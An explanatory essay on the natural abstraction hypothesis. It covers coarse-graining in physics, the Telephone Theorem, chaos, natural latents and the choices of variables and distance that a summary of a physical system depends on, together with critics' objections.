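# Physical coarse-graining as an argument that abstractions are features of the world

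## What would it mean for an abstraction to be a feature of the world?

An abstraction is a short description that stands in for a long one. The standard example from physics is a gas, which consists of a huge number of moving atoms, yet an engineer can describe it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature. Physicists have disagreed, almost since they began to explain heat by the motion of atoms, about whether such descriptions reflect how matter behaves or only what people can measure and care about. Research on artificial intelligence has revived the question through the natural abstraction hypothesis, the proposal that many human concepts are summaries that very different minds would also arrive at. The argument for this hypothesis starts from the example of a gas in a box.

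### Three numbers in place of 10²³

A sealed one-litre box of helium at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. If each atom behaves like a tiny hard ball, three numbers give its position and three more its velocity. A complete description of the gas at one instant therefore takes about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers, which would take nearly five million billion years to read aloud at one per second. Physicists call such a description a microstate.

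John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, names three quantities that remain informative about balls bouncing in a box: their total energy, their number, and the volume of the box. The same quantities predict the behaviour of a litre of helium whose atoms have about 152 joules of energy of motion. The pressure of a simple gas like helium is two thirds of this energy divided by the volume, or about 101,000 pascals here, and the energy per atom fixes the temperature. If a partition gives way and the helium spreads into an empty litre next door, with no heat passing through the walls, the energy and number of atoms stay the same while the volume doubles. The pressure therefore settles at half its old value and the temperature at its old one. These predictions don't use the position of any atom. Adding the positions, even to six decimal places, would not improve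 them, because collisions quickly magnify the smallest measurement error.

A macrovariable is a quantity computed from the microstate that leaves out most of its detail. Energy is a macrovariable because it is the sum of the energies of all the atoms, with no record of how much each atom had. Temperature and pressure are macrovariables too. Using a macrovariable is coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a less detailed one by grouping many microstates together. For example, ten coins in a row can fall in 1,024 ways. Counting the heads sorts those ways into eleven groups, and the largest group, with five heads, has 252 members.

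The rows and microstates can be sorted in many other ways. One could group the rows by how the seventh coin fell, or the helium's microstates by whether one marked atom is in the left half of the box. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore treat every set of macrovariables as a way of dividing up the space of microstates, and ask why one division should be better than another. The accounts of "natural" summaries discussed below are attempts to answer that question.

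### How much does a summary keep?

Answering this question requires a measure of what a summary retains. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how many bits you learn about one variable by knowing another, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If you toss two fair coins separately, you learn nothing about one by looking at the other, so their mutual information is 0 bits. If someone always sets the second coin to match the first, it is 1 bit. If the match succeeds nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is uncertainty in bits. For the perfect match, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

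Suppose someone tosses two coins in secret and reveals only that they fell the same way. You have learned one bit, since four possibilities have shrunk to two, but each coin taken alone is still as likely to be heads as tails. All the information is about the relation between the coins. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* argues that most of what an observer knows about the starting state of a gas ends up in this form, spread over relations among digits that no instrument measures.

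This measure lets us define a good summary. Let X be the current microstate, Y something far from it in time or space (such as the same gas an hour later, or a gauge at the other end of a pipe), and S a summary computed from X. S can't carry more information about Y than X does, so I(S;Y) is at most I(X;Y). A good summary comes close to this maximum while being far shorter than X. The definition needs both conditions, because the microstate itself reaches the maximum but takes 10²³ numbers to specify, and a summary that puts all microstates into one group is as short as possible but carries no information about Y.

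Three numbers can come near the ceiling for a gas partly because energy is conserved, meaning that the dynamics leave its total unchanged. When two atoms collide, one gains exactly the energy the other loses, so the total in an insulated box is the same at midnight as it was at noon. Scale separation also helps. This is a gap between fast or small processes and slow or large ones, which lets someone describe the slow or large ones without following the rest. A helium atom in the box collides several billion times a second, while a real box with slightly leaky insulation may take minutes to cool. An engineer who wants the cooling curve needs only the average effect of the collisions.

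### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), thinks the gas is typical. A gear is a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends on a single number, the gear's angle of rotation. A resistor affects a distant part of a circuit through the relation between voltage and current, whatever its molecules are doing. A sled's speed on a slope might be influenced by anything from the weather to the phase of the moon, but perhaps a dozen things have to stay fixed for the speed to be the same each time. "Far away" here can mean distant in space, later in time, or further along a chain of causes.

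*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the generalisation into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning ways of building a mind, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

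Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and expects convergence to rest more on theorems. The proposed test for the first two is to simulate a realistic system in fine detail. Abstractability would be tested by checking whether only a small amount of information reaches distant parts of the system, and human-compatibility by checking whether that information amounts to anything a person would recognise. The proposed test for convergence is to train a learning system in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then look for those abstractions inside the learning system.

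The claim about human concepts has varied in strength. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. The Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides of a talk on the same idea, uses the weaker phrase "most human concepts". The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it gives no way to predict which concepts are the exceptions, and for some purposes the exceptions might be the ones that matter.

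AI researchers care because people's goals are about things like trees, cars and other people, and a machine built to serve those goals must represent the same things. If the hypothesis is right, a neural network that models the world well will contain something close to the human concept of a tree, and an engineer with the right mathematics could find it there. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth adds an argument from how children learn words. A learner who treated every possible rule for sorting images into "apple" and "not apple" as equally likely would need something like two to the power of a million labelled examples, but babies need only one or two. They must therefore start with a strong bias towards certain groupings, and natural abstractions would explain which ones. It is hard to dispute that babies have such a bias, but it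 could just as easily come from the kind of brain they share with the adults teaching them as from the apples themselves.

### Four claims that come apart

The baby example slides from a fact about learners to a conclusion about the world, and discussions of the hypothesis often make the same slide. It helps to separate four claims about any proposed summary:

(a) A good short summary exists.

(b) It is unique: no different summary does the job as well.

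(c) Capable observers will use it.

(d) It is the concept that humans have.

Claim (a) is the least controversial, at least for gases and gears. Claim (b) is much stronger. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed calling them the "useful" and "unique" abstraction hypotheses, and observed that the success of science supports only the useful one. The commenter also thought that the persistence of rival schools within a science counts against uniqueness.

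Uniqueness also needs careful wording. Shalizi and Moore point out that, for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume sort the microstates into the same groups as temperature and entropy do. These are two ways of describing the same summary, so they are consistent with (b). The choice of level is a harder case. Thermodynamics describes the gas by totals for the whole box, while hydrodynamics describes it by densities that vary from place to place, and a single thermodynamic state covers many hydrodynamic ones. Both theories have held up in tests. A summary is therefore unique at most for a given range of predictions. For example, forecasting how a sound wave crosses the box requires local densities that aren't needed to forecast the final pressure.

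Wentworth's own version of (b) allows many summaries but requires gaps between them. In a reply to comments on the 2021 post, Wentworth argues that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete, so no two are arbitrarily close together. People might have one notion of snow or seventeen, but two people would not have notions of snow that differ only very slightly. This would explain how a few examples can be enough to determine the meaning of a word.

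One can accept (a) and (b) and still reject (c). Wentworth grants that islanders near the equator may never form a concept of snow. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, argues that even if general relativity is the objectively correct way to think about gravity, an agent that has no interest in gravity, or whose brain struggles with the mathematics, will not come to believe it. Wentworth's reply to the essay narrows (c) to systems with fairly general-purpose abilities that deal with mostly the same environment. Wentworth says it would count as a refutation if such systems had different goals and constraints and still failed to converge. This concession is welcome because a claim about "a wide variety" of minds is otherwise very hard to refute.

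The inference fails in the other direction too. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies although their ancestors were very different, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) uses them as a model for concepts. The laws of moving through water explain part of the resemblance. The rest depends on their shared backbone; squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look very different. Similarly, minds that learn under similar pressures from similar data may settle on similar concepts, and their agreement alone does not show whether the cause is in the world or in the learners. Evidence for (c) is therefore weak evidence for (b).

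As for (d), the history of physics provides a counterexample to any automatic link. Energy is the best macrovariable for an isolated gas, and gases conserved it for billions of years before physicists arrived at the concept in the nineteenth century. The everyday idea of hot and cold also differs from temperature, since a metal railing feels colder on a winter morning than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Some human concepts may correspond even less closely to features of the world. Another commenter on the 2021 post found it plausible that "tree" depends mostly on trees, but doubted that "justice" depends mostly on anything outside human social instincts and their history.

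Physics bears most directly on (a) and (b). A conservation law or a detailed simulation can show that a few numbers carry nearly all the information that reaches a distant place, and sometimes that every other summary of the same size carries less. It cannot show that some language already has a word for those numbers, or that a mind will find them worth using, which depends on what the mind wants and how much computation they take. An experiment on magnets could be excellent evidence for (a) and (b) and irrelevant to (d). A neural network that learns to recognise apples from photographs that people took is limited evidence for (c) and adds little to (a) or (b). Findings about cells, markets or moral concepts need to be sorted in the same way before anyone combines them.

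### The world or the observer?

Two simple pictures lie behind the four claims. In one, the world settles everything. An observer can choose whether to study the gas, but not which quantities its atoms conserve, and therefore not which summary predicts well. Melting ice seems to support this picture, because ice melts whether or not anyone is looking. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that entropy, which increases as ice melts, measures only a person's ignorance of the molecules. Shalizi and Moore object that on this view "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which they call absurd.

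On the opposite view, an observer's abstractions depend entirely on its interests. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a player moves a cursor and flips squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both see the whole grid, and both must play from a program too short to list what to do in every situation. The essay predicts that the first program will distinguish top from bottom and the second will distinguish rim from middle, although the grid is the same for both. This is a thought experiment that was not tested on trained systems, but the prediction is plausible. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) extends the view to physics, arguing that even the summary of a gas depends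 on choices that the atoms do not determine.

Taking an interest in a poor set of variables does not make it predict well, which would be odd if the observer's interests were all that mattered. But if the world alone determined the right description, Shalizi and Moore argue, physicists would have to use a single level of description, and they successfully use several. They conclude that macrostates are both objective and subjective. People choose which quantities to observe, and the dynamics determine whether those quantities are enough to predict their own future or observers must look for more.

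## How does local physics lead to summaries that do not depend on an observer?

Shalizi and Moore's conclusion leaves open how much choosing there is for observers to do. Wentworth's answer is that for many physical systems there is very little. The argument starts from the way influences travel through matter and ends with the claim that any observer, however intelligent, will arrive at the same few numbers. It has six steps:

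1. Physical influence is local. An event affects a distant place only by way of everything in between, and the far future only by way of the near future.
2. One can therefore divide the space or time between a source and a distant observer into successive layers, each of which gets its information about the source from the layer before.
3. The amount of information about the source cannot grow from one layer to the next.
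4. It cannot fall below zero either, so it eventually levels off. From then on, whatever remains passes from layer to layer with almost no loss.
5. Information passes without loss only if some quantity carries it that an observer could compute from either of two neighbouring layers with the same result.
6. In most systems with many interacting parts, chaos prevents nearly every quantity from lasting in this way. The few that last, such as total energy, form the summary.

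The steps up to the fifth make up a mathematical result that Wentworth presented in *The Telephone Theorem*. Mathematics alone can't establish the claim about chaos, because that claim is about matter.

### A message passed down a line

The theorem takes its name from the game in which people whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled at the end. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each person passes it on wrongly one time in ten. The first listener then has 0.53 bits of information about the original message, the second 0.32 bits, the tenth less than a hundredth of a bit, and the twentieth only about a ten-thousandth. If the message is longer, players who garble its words may still preserve its length, and the last person then learns only the length. Over a long line, information either passes through nearly every step nearly perfectly or disappears.

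The amount of information about the original message never grows, because each player hears only the player before. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality and write it as I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ), where M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth player whispers. Since the information never grows and can't fall below zero, it must level off. Once it has, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain the same information about M₀, so someone who heard only Mₙ and someone who heard only Mₙ₊₁ would assign the same probability to every possible original message. One can therefore compute the same probabilities from either whisper, or in symbols f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁). Wentworth calls such an agreement a deterministic constraint.

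Matter resembles the game because physics is local. When a thermometer measures a toaster's temperature from some distance away, the heat passes through successive layers of air, each cooler than the last. This cooling is predictable, so an observer can correct for it and no information is lost. Unpredictable disturbances such as draughts do destroy information. For a sealed box of gas, the layers can be snapshots of the whole box at successive moments. Energy, volume and the number of molecules are the same in every snapshot, so they can carry information into the far future.

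Few quantities agree exactly from one layer to the next, but the theorem only requires the agreement to become exact in the limit. Wentworth illustrates this with string. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, and then repeats the process with each new piece. If each cut is off by about a millimetre, the error along any single line of copies grows to about 3 mm after ten generations and 10 mm after a hundred. But the average length of a whole generation drifts by only about 1 mm in total, even over endless generations, because the number of strings doubles each time and their errors increasingly cancel. Very few of the quantities that people have names for are strictly conserved, so many of them probably last in this way, through large numbers of imperfect copies.

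Leon Lang, in a comment on the post, called the mathematics "pretty tautological". On Lang's reading, the theorem shows only that a set of probabilities about M₀ is all one needs to keep to predict M₀, and that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing. It gives no method for finding quantities like pressure. Lang also noted that the theorem keeps one end of the line fixed and describes what ever more distant layers reveal about a single source. This doesn't show that one short summary of a nearby object is enough to predict many different distant things. Both points are fair. The theorem restricts the form a long-range summary can take, but identifying the summary requires physics.

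The theorem would yield no useful summary of a gas if the snapshots were exact. In classical mechanics, the exact microstate at one moment fixes the microstate at every other moment, so no information would ever disappear and all 10²³ numbers would count as conserved. The argument therefore needs some loss of precision, however small, and something that makes a small loss matter.

### What chaos destroys

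Chaos has that effect. Suppose a player shoots the first ball in a row of frictionless billiard balls at slightly the wrong angle. Each ball is 5.7 cm wide, and their centres are 57 cm apart. The first ball strikes the second off centre and sends it away at a worse angle. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the spacing divided by the width of a ball, which here is ten, so after n collisions the error has grown by a factor of about ten to the power n. An initial error of a thousandth of a degree grows to several degrees after four collisions, enough to miss the next ball.

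Collisions conserve the total energy, so they do not amplify an error in an estimate of it. A player who knows the energy of the shot to within 1% still knows the total to within 1% after a million collisions.

A prediction can remain useful while its error grows, if the quantity being predicted grows just as fast. Suppose a biologist counts 1,000 bacteria with an error of 1%, and the colony doubles every hour. Ten hours later the estimate is off by about 10,000, but the colony has grown to about a million, so the error is still 1%. Billiard balls are different because the table stays the same size while the error grows. Once the error in a ball's position is as large as the table, the forecast is no help in locating the ball.

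Predictions lose precision much faster for a gas than for a billiard table. In air at room temperature and pressure, a molecule about 0.37 nanometres across travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. According to the billiard formula, each collision therefore multiplies the error by 70/0.37, or about 190, which removes over two decimal digits of precision. Measurements of every molecule to six digits would be useless for predicting their motion after three collisions, which take less than half a billionth of a second. Predicting their motion for one second would require knowing the starting state to about 15 billion digits.

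A row of billiard balls is a crude model of a gas, but more careful methods also show that small differences grow exponentially. *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities* calculates how fast two nearly identical states of a dilute gas move apart, and simulations of colliding hard spheres agree closely with the calculation.

Shielding the gas would not help much. Hammett, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, cites a textbook exercise in which the gravity of one electron at the edge of the universe is enough to completely change the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions, or less than ten billionths of a second. Hammett also warns against reading too much into such examples. Chaos changes the details but leaves the constraints on them in place. A butterfly might make it rain in New York on July 28 instead of July 30, but it cannot make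 it snow there in July.

### Would a superintelligence do better?

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, used a simplified game of pinball to test the idea that only limited minds need the three numbers for a gas, and that a far more intelligent observer would track the atoms instead. The board is flat and frictionless, with three round disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

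Two paths that start side by side meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave in slightly different directions. As they cross the 5 cm gap, the distance between them grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. If they start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, they are 5 mm apart after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm apart after 12. One path can then hit the next disk squarely while the other misses it.

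Precision limits how many of the ball's bounces can be predicted. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the rules of the game are already known and following the ball takes only school geometry. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and better machined parts might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about four bounces to the forecast.

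Heninger sets the limit at the width of an atom partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This seems too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow forecasts of about 22 bounces. Heninger's conclusion still holds, because 22 bounces is very few for an unlimited intellect, and in practice the vibrating atoms of the disks would lower the number. The limit applies only to forecasting, and an agent that can keep intervening has less need of long forecasts. Heninger notes that professional players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it to them.

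*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a gas. Any real observer, including a superintelligence, starts with some uncertainty about the molecules, and the collisions multiply it. After a short time, the observer's best prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds, given the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. This holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a machine with an entirely different kind of mind. Wentworth calls the argument "territory-first" because it is mostly about the gas rather than the mind that models it. The alternative, "mind-first" approach is to train neural networks on data from real physical systems and look for recurring structures inside the networks.

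The territory-first argument still depends on an observer being uncertain about something, but it hardly matters who is uncertain or by how much. In less than a ten-millionth of a second, an observer who knew every molecule to 600 digits would have only the same three numbers to forecast with as one who knew six digits. This is a strong reason to think that the summary of an undisturbed gas is a feature of the gas. The argument applies only to forecasts beyond that brief interval, and it assumes that the observer lacks precision. An observer may also lack computing power, which is a separate limitation.

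### Two conditions on a summary

The Telephone Theorem describes an infinitely long line of layers, whereas most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth has accepted this criticism and admitted that the finite case was harder than expected. The theorem's summary may also depend on how one draws the layers.

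*Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a follow-up post by Wentworth, addresses the choice of layers by considering which information exists in many places at once. For example, someone could estimate the speed of a turning gear from any patch of its metal. If they erase the record of one patch, refill it at random in a way that fits all the other patches, and repeat this for patch after patch, the vibrations of individual atoms soon bear no relation to the original ones. The speed of the gear survives because the untouched patches always preserve it. The copies have to be accurate, however. If the only two copies are a coin and a written record of how it fell, and the record is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred rounds of erasing and refilling will remove nearly all trace of the original toss.

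Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a form that works for finite systems. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ (the Greek letter lambda) be a latent variable. The two conditions are:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other. In symbols, P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × P(X₂|Λ), or equivalently I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
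- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0, where H(Λ|X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An approximate natural latent satisfies them to within a small error, measured in bits.

For example, suppose we toss three coins, A, B and C, and X₁ consists of A and B while X₂ consists of A and C. Coin A is a natural latent because each part shows how it fell and nothing else connects them. Other variables meet only one of the two conditions. The pair A and B mediates between the parts but is not redundant, because we cannot work out B from X₂. A constant, such as the number 7, is trivially redundant because we know it without looking at either part, but it does not mediate, because it does not account for what the parts share.

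By the main theorem, any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable, and suppose that someone who knows Λ is still unsure about Λ′. That person could learn Λ′ by looking at X₁, which alone determines it. But Λ′ is also a feature of X₂, so the person would have learned something about X₂ by looking at X₁. This is impossible, because Λ is a mediator and so X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. Λ must therefore already determine Λ′.

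The same reasoning works when the conditions hold only approximately. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a short proof using standard inequalities about information. For two parts, it comes to

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. The right side contains the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. If all three errors are small, Λ nearly determines Λ′. Allowing for small errors matters because exact natural latents are rare outside textbook examples.

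### Uniqueness and translation

A natural latent is unique except for how its information is labeled, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit label the same temperatures differently. If two variables are both natural latents over the same two parts, each is a mediator and each is redundant, so each determines the other. A natural latent is also the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts share, because every other mediator determines it. It is the largest redundant summary too, because it determines every other variable that an observer could read off either part alone. For cases where a natural latent exists, this amounts to a proof of claim (b) from the opening section, that no different summary works as well.

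The theorem also bears on whether two minds can understand each other. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise have nothing in common. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's is guaranteed to determine it, whatever his is, because his is a mediator and hers is redundant.

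Only a redundant variable gives Alice this guarantee. X₁ is a mediator, since someone who has seen all of X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Bob might therefore use the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, or the whole of X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice must be able to work out her concept from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

The theorem guarantees that some function can extract the information in Alice's concept from Bob's, but not the reverse. Bob may keep far more than Alice does, such as the position of every atom in X₁, and then nobody could reconstruct his concept from hers. Bob also need not have a separate word or mechanism for Alice's concept. The theorem is therefore not enough for an engineer who hopes to find the human concept of a tree inside a neural network, because the function might be hard to find.

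### Coins, gases and slow changes

Wentworth and Lorell check the theorem on a case where they can calculate the errors. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority from the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch will usually have the same majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, because either side could easily come up more often.

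The general form of the theorem counts the redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty left about the majority once the bias is known. But Carol can read the first majority exactly from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits. The majority is not a natural latent here, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time.

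In a gas at equilibrium, the natural latent is temperature. Suppose two small chunks of helium come from different parts of a box, and each is a few thousandths of a millimetre wide and contains about a billion atoms. The energy of the atoms in either chunk gives the temperature of the whole box to within about a hundredth of a degree, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Because of chaos, the detailed motions in chunks that aren't too close together should be independent given the temperature, so temperature should also mediate between them.

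Wentworth and Lorell offer the gas as an intuitive example and do not calculate its errors. The two conditions also conflict over the last few digits of the temperature. If an observer rounds the temperature coarsely, the chunks will agree on it, but each will still carry some information about the digits that the rounding removed. If the rounding is very fine, the chunks will disagree. This hardly matters to an engineer, but it means that "the temperature" in the theorem is slightly imprecise.

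The two parts can also be the same system at two different times. One example is a counter on a board with two rooms of 100 squares each. At every step it jumps to a random square, nearly always in the same room, and about once in a million steps it crosses to the other room. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The counter's present square helps predict its square 1,000 steps later only by identifying the room it is in now. The later square identifies the present room with only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. The room is therefore an approximate natural latent between the two times, and the square is not.

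The result depends on the gap between the two rates of change. After ten million steps, the counter has probably crossed about ten times and its starting room no longer matters. The only natural latent left is the empty one, which carries no information. Likewise, the energy of the gas in a slightly leaky box is a good summary only long after a single collision but well before the box has cooled. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever a system has such a separation of timescales. This makes the idea useful outside idealised physics, where hardly any quantity stays constant forever.

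### What the theorems leave open

The theorem guarantees translation only between two agents who make the same predictions about the same observable quantities and divide those quantities into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Both assumptions are substantial, and a different division can give a different natural latent or none at all. Each agent must also have a variable that accounts for the entire connection between the parts. An agent with no interest in one of the parts might never build such a variable, and then the theorem does not apply to it. The proof therefore supports claim (c), that capable observers will use the summary, only for observers who are already trying to explain the same thing.

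The theorems do not show that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both parts, and the parts are otherwise independent. Many systems do not meet this condition even approximately. Three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example, with each toss as one part. A natural latent would have to be readable from any single toss, so it could contain at most the result of that toss. But the first toss doesn't determine the second, so the result is not redundant. The bias would mediate between the tosses, but one toss isn't enough to work it out. With 1,000 tosses split into two halves, each half gives a reasonable estimate of the bias, so an approximate natural latent becomes plausible.

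Knowing a natural latent is not enough to give a theory. The conditions for a natural latent may single out pressure, volume and temperature as the quantities to keep, but they do little to determine the gas law that connects them. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists the form of such laws among the unsolved problems, along with how a mind or a machine would represent the summary.

The most serious gap in the Telephone Theorem is that it does not limit how many quantities can survive from layer to layer, while the natural abstraction hypothesis says that the summary is much smaller than the system. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the claim of a much smaller summary "basically proven" for worlds with local laws like ours, while noting that the dimension of the summary "hasn't actually been addressed yet", even though size was central to the claim. Wentworth later conceded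 that the statement was too strong. Intuitions from physics had suggested that whatever survives must be low-dimensional, which Wentworth now thinks is arguably not true in general.

A very thin gas shows how local physics could fail to produce a short summary. At a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure, an air molecule travels about 70 cm between collisions with other molecules, so in a one-litre box it nearly always hits a wall first. If the walls were perfectly smooth and rigid, each bounce would reverse the molecule's motion in one direction and leave its speed unchanged. If the molecules also never collided with each other, each would keep its own three speeds (one for each direction) forever. The laws would be as local as in any other gas, and the Telephone Theorem would still hold, but the summary would need three numbers for every molecule. Real walls consist of jostling atoms that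 exchange energy with the gas and soon scramble the individual speeds, but the theorem doesn't imply that this happens.

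## Which choices are made before any summary counts as natural?

Even for an ordinary gas, where the physics does supply a short summary, the definitions can't be applied until someone has divided the system into parts, decided what distance counts as "far away", specified what an observer can measure and control, and chosen what to predict. If these choices were arbitrary, the resulting summary would be arbitrary too, but some of them leave much less freedom than others.

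### Dividing the system into parts

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂, the two parts of a system, as separated in space or time. Their mathematics also allows stranger divisions, and switching to one of these can eliminate a natural latent.

In the earlier example of three coins A, B and C, with each toss written as 0 or 1, the parts X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C) have coin A as their natural latent. Suppose we keep the first part as it is, but replace the first digit of the second part with 0 if it matches the first digit of X₁ and with 1 if it doesn't. The digits always match, so the new parts are Y₁ = (A, B) and Y₂ = (0, C). Anyone who has both new parts can work out both old ones, so the recoding loses no information. But Y₁ and Y₂ share no information with each other, so the only natural latent between them is the empty one. Running the recoding backwards would create a shared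 variable between two parts that had none.

Image files do something similar. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour, which is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of redundancy. A JPEG file stores the average brightness and colour of each small block as a difference from the previous block, so it records the colour where the frame begins and mostly small corrections after that. The picture on the screen still shows the colour in every patch of the frame.

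Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan, three AI safety researchers, turned this dependence on the choice of variables into a general objection to the theory. Their example is a pair of particles that always lie on the same side of some point, so that each particle's position gives information about the other's. One can describe the pair equally well by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles, and physicists use both descriptions. Suppose the centre and the gap vary independently, each along a bell curve, the centre by about 10 cm and the gap by about 1 cm. Either particle's position then gives about 3.3 bits of information about the other's, but the centre gives no information about the gap.

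Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables. On this view, variables that mix five distant patches of space make no sense, because an agent's sensory data will not normally arrive mixed that way. One can still relabel the contents of a single patch, but this affects neither mediation nor redundancy.

The critics remained doubtful. They answered that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this mixes every particle with every other. They also pointed out that many local recodings can add up to a global one. In a JPEG, for example, each step compares only neighbouring blocks, yet the colour is no longer in every part of the file.

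The centre of mass seems a weaker counterexample than the critics suggest. A physicist can calculate with it and still ask what different regions of space have in common, which matters to observers because they occupy particular places. But this does not determine how big the regions should be. The energy of a single helium atom gives the temperature of the box only to within about 80%, so temperature is not a natural latent between single atoms. Regions about 65 nanometres wide, with about 6,700 atoms each, give it to within 1%. Physicists make a similar choice when they pick blocks for renormalization, the repeated coarse-graining they apply to phase transitions.

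Locality also does not determine whether the parts should be regions, objects or records. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on a floor, photographs from different corners of the room each show that there are three objects, so the number is redundant across the photographs. It is not redundant across the objects, because none of them alone shows how many there are.

Quantum physics has a version of the same problem. A wavefunction, the complete mathematical description of a quantum system, often develops into a sum of components that each look like one ordinary outcome, such as a Geiger counter that has clicked or one that hasn't. Physicists call these components branches but still lack a precise definition of them. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, argues that such a definition could replace the human notion of measurement in the axioms of quantum theory.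 Branches are hard to define because the same wavefunction can be split into a sum in many ways. For example, the spins of two atoms can be in a state that splits equally well into "both up" plus "both down" or into "both left" plus "both right". If a third atom also records up or down, only the first split gives three matching records.

Spatial locality also narrows the choice of branches in a wavefunction. Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, proved that quantities with records in several separate regions of space pick out a single set of branches, provided that one first chooses a length scale for the regions and that the records of different quantities do not overlap too much. *Wavefunction branching* (2023) instead defines branches by how hard it would be to make them interfere with one another. This definition does not require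 redundant records, but it sometimes allows several incompatible sets of branches for the same state. The uniqueness in Riedel's result therefore seems to depend largely on spatial redundancy. That requirement may be too strict, because Riedel later argued, as *Wavefunction branching* notes, that branches with redundant records probably can't account for everything that looks classical.

### How far is far away?

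The summary of a sealed gas depends on whether "far away" means far in space or far in time. Distant chunks of the gas share a temperature and a density, while the whole box has the same energy, volume and number of atoms at distant moments. The second summary contains more information, because a chunk's temperature and density don't reveal whether the box holds one litre or a thousand.

Distance along a chain of causes can differ from distance in space. The text of an email reaches a computer 10,000 km away without losing a letter, while the movements of the air in the sender's room leave no usable trace in the next street. A definition based on causes accounts for the email, but it requires a graph of which things affect which, and one must already have divided the world into things to draw that graph.

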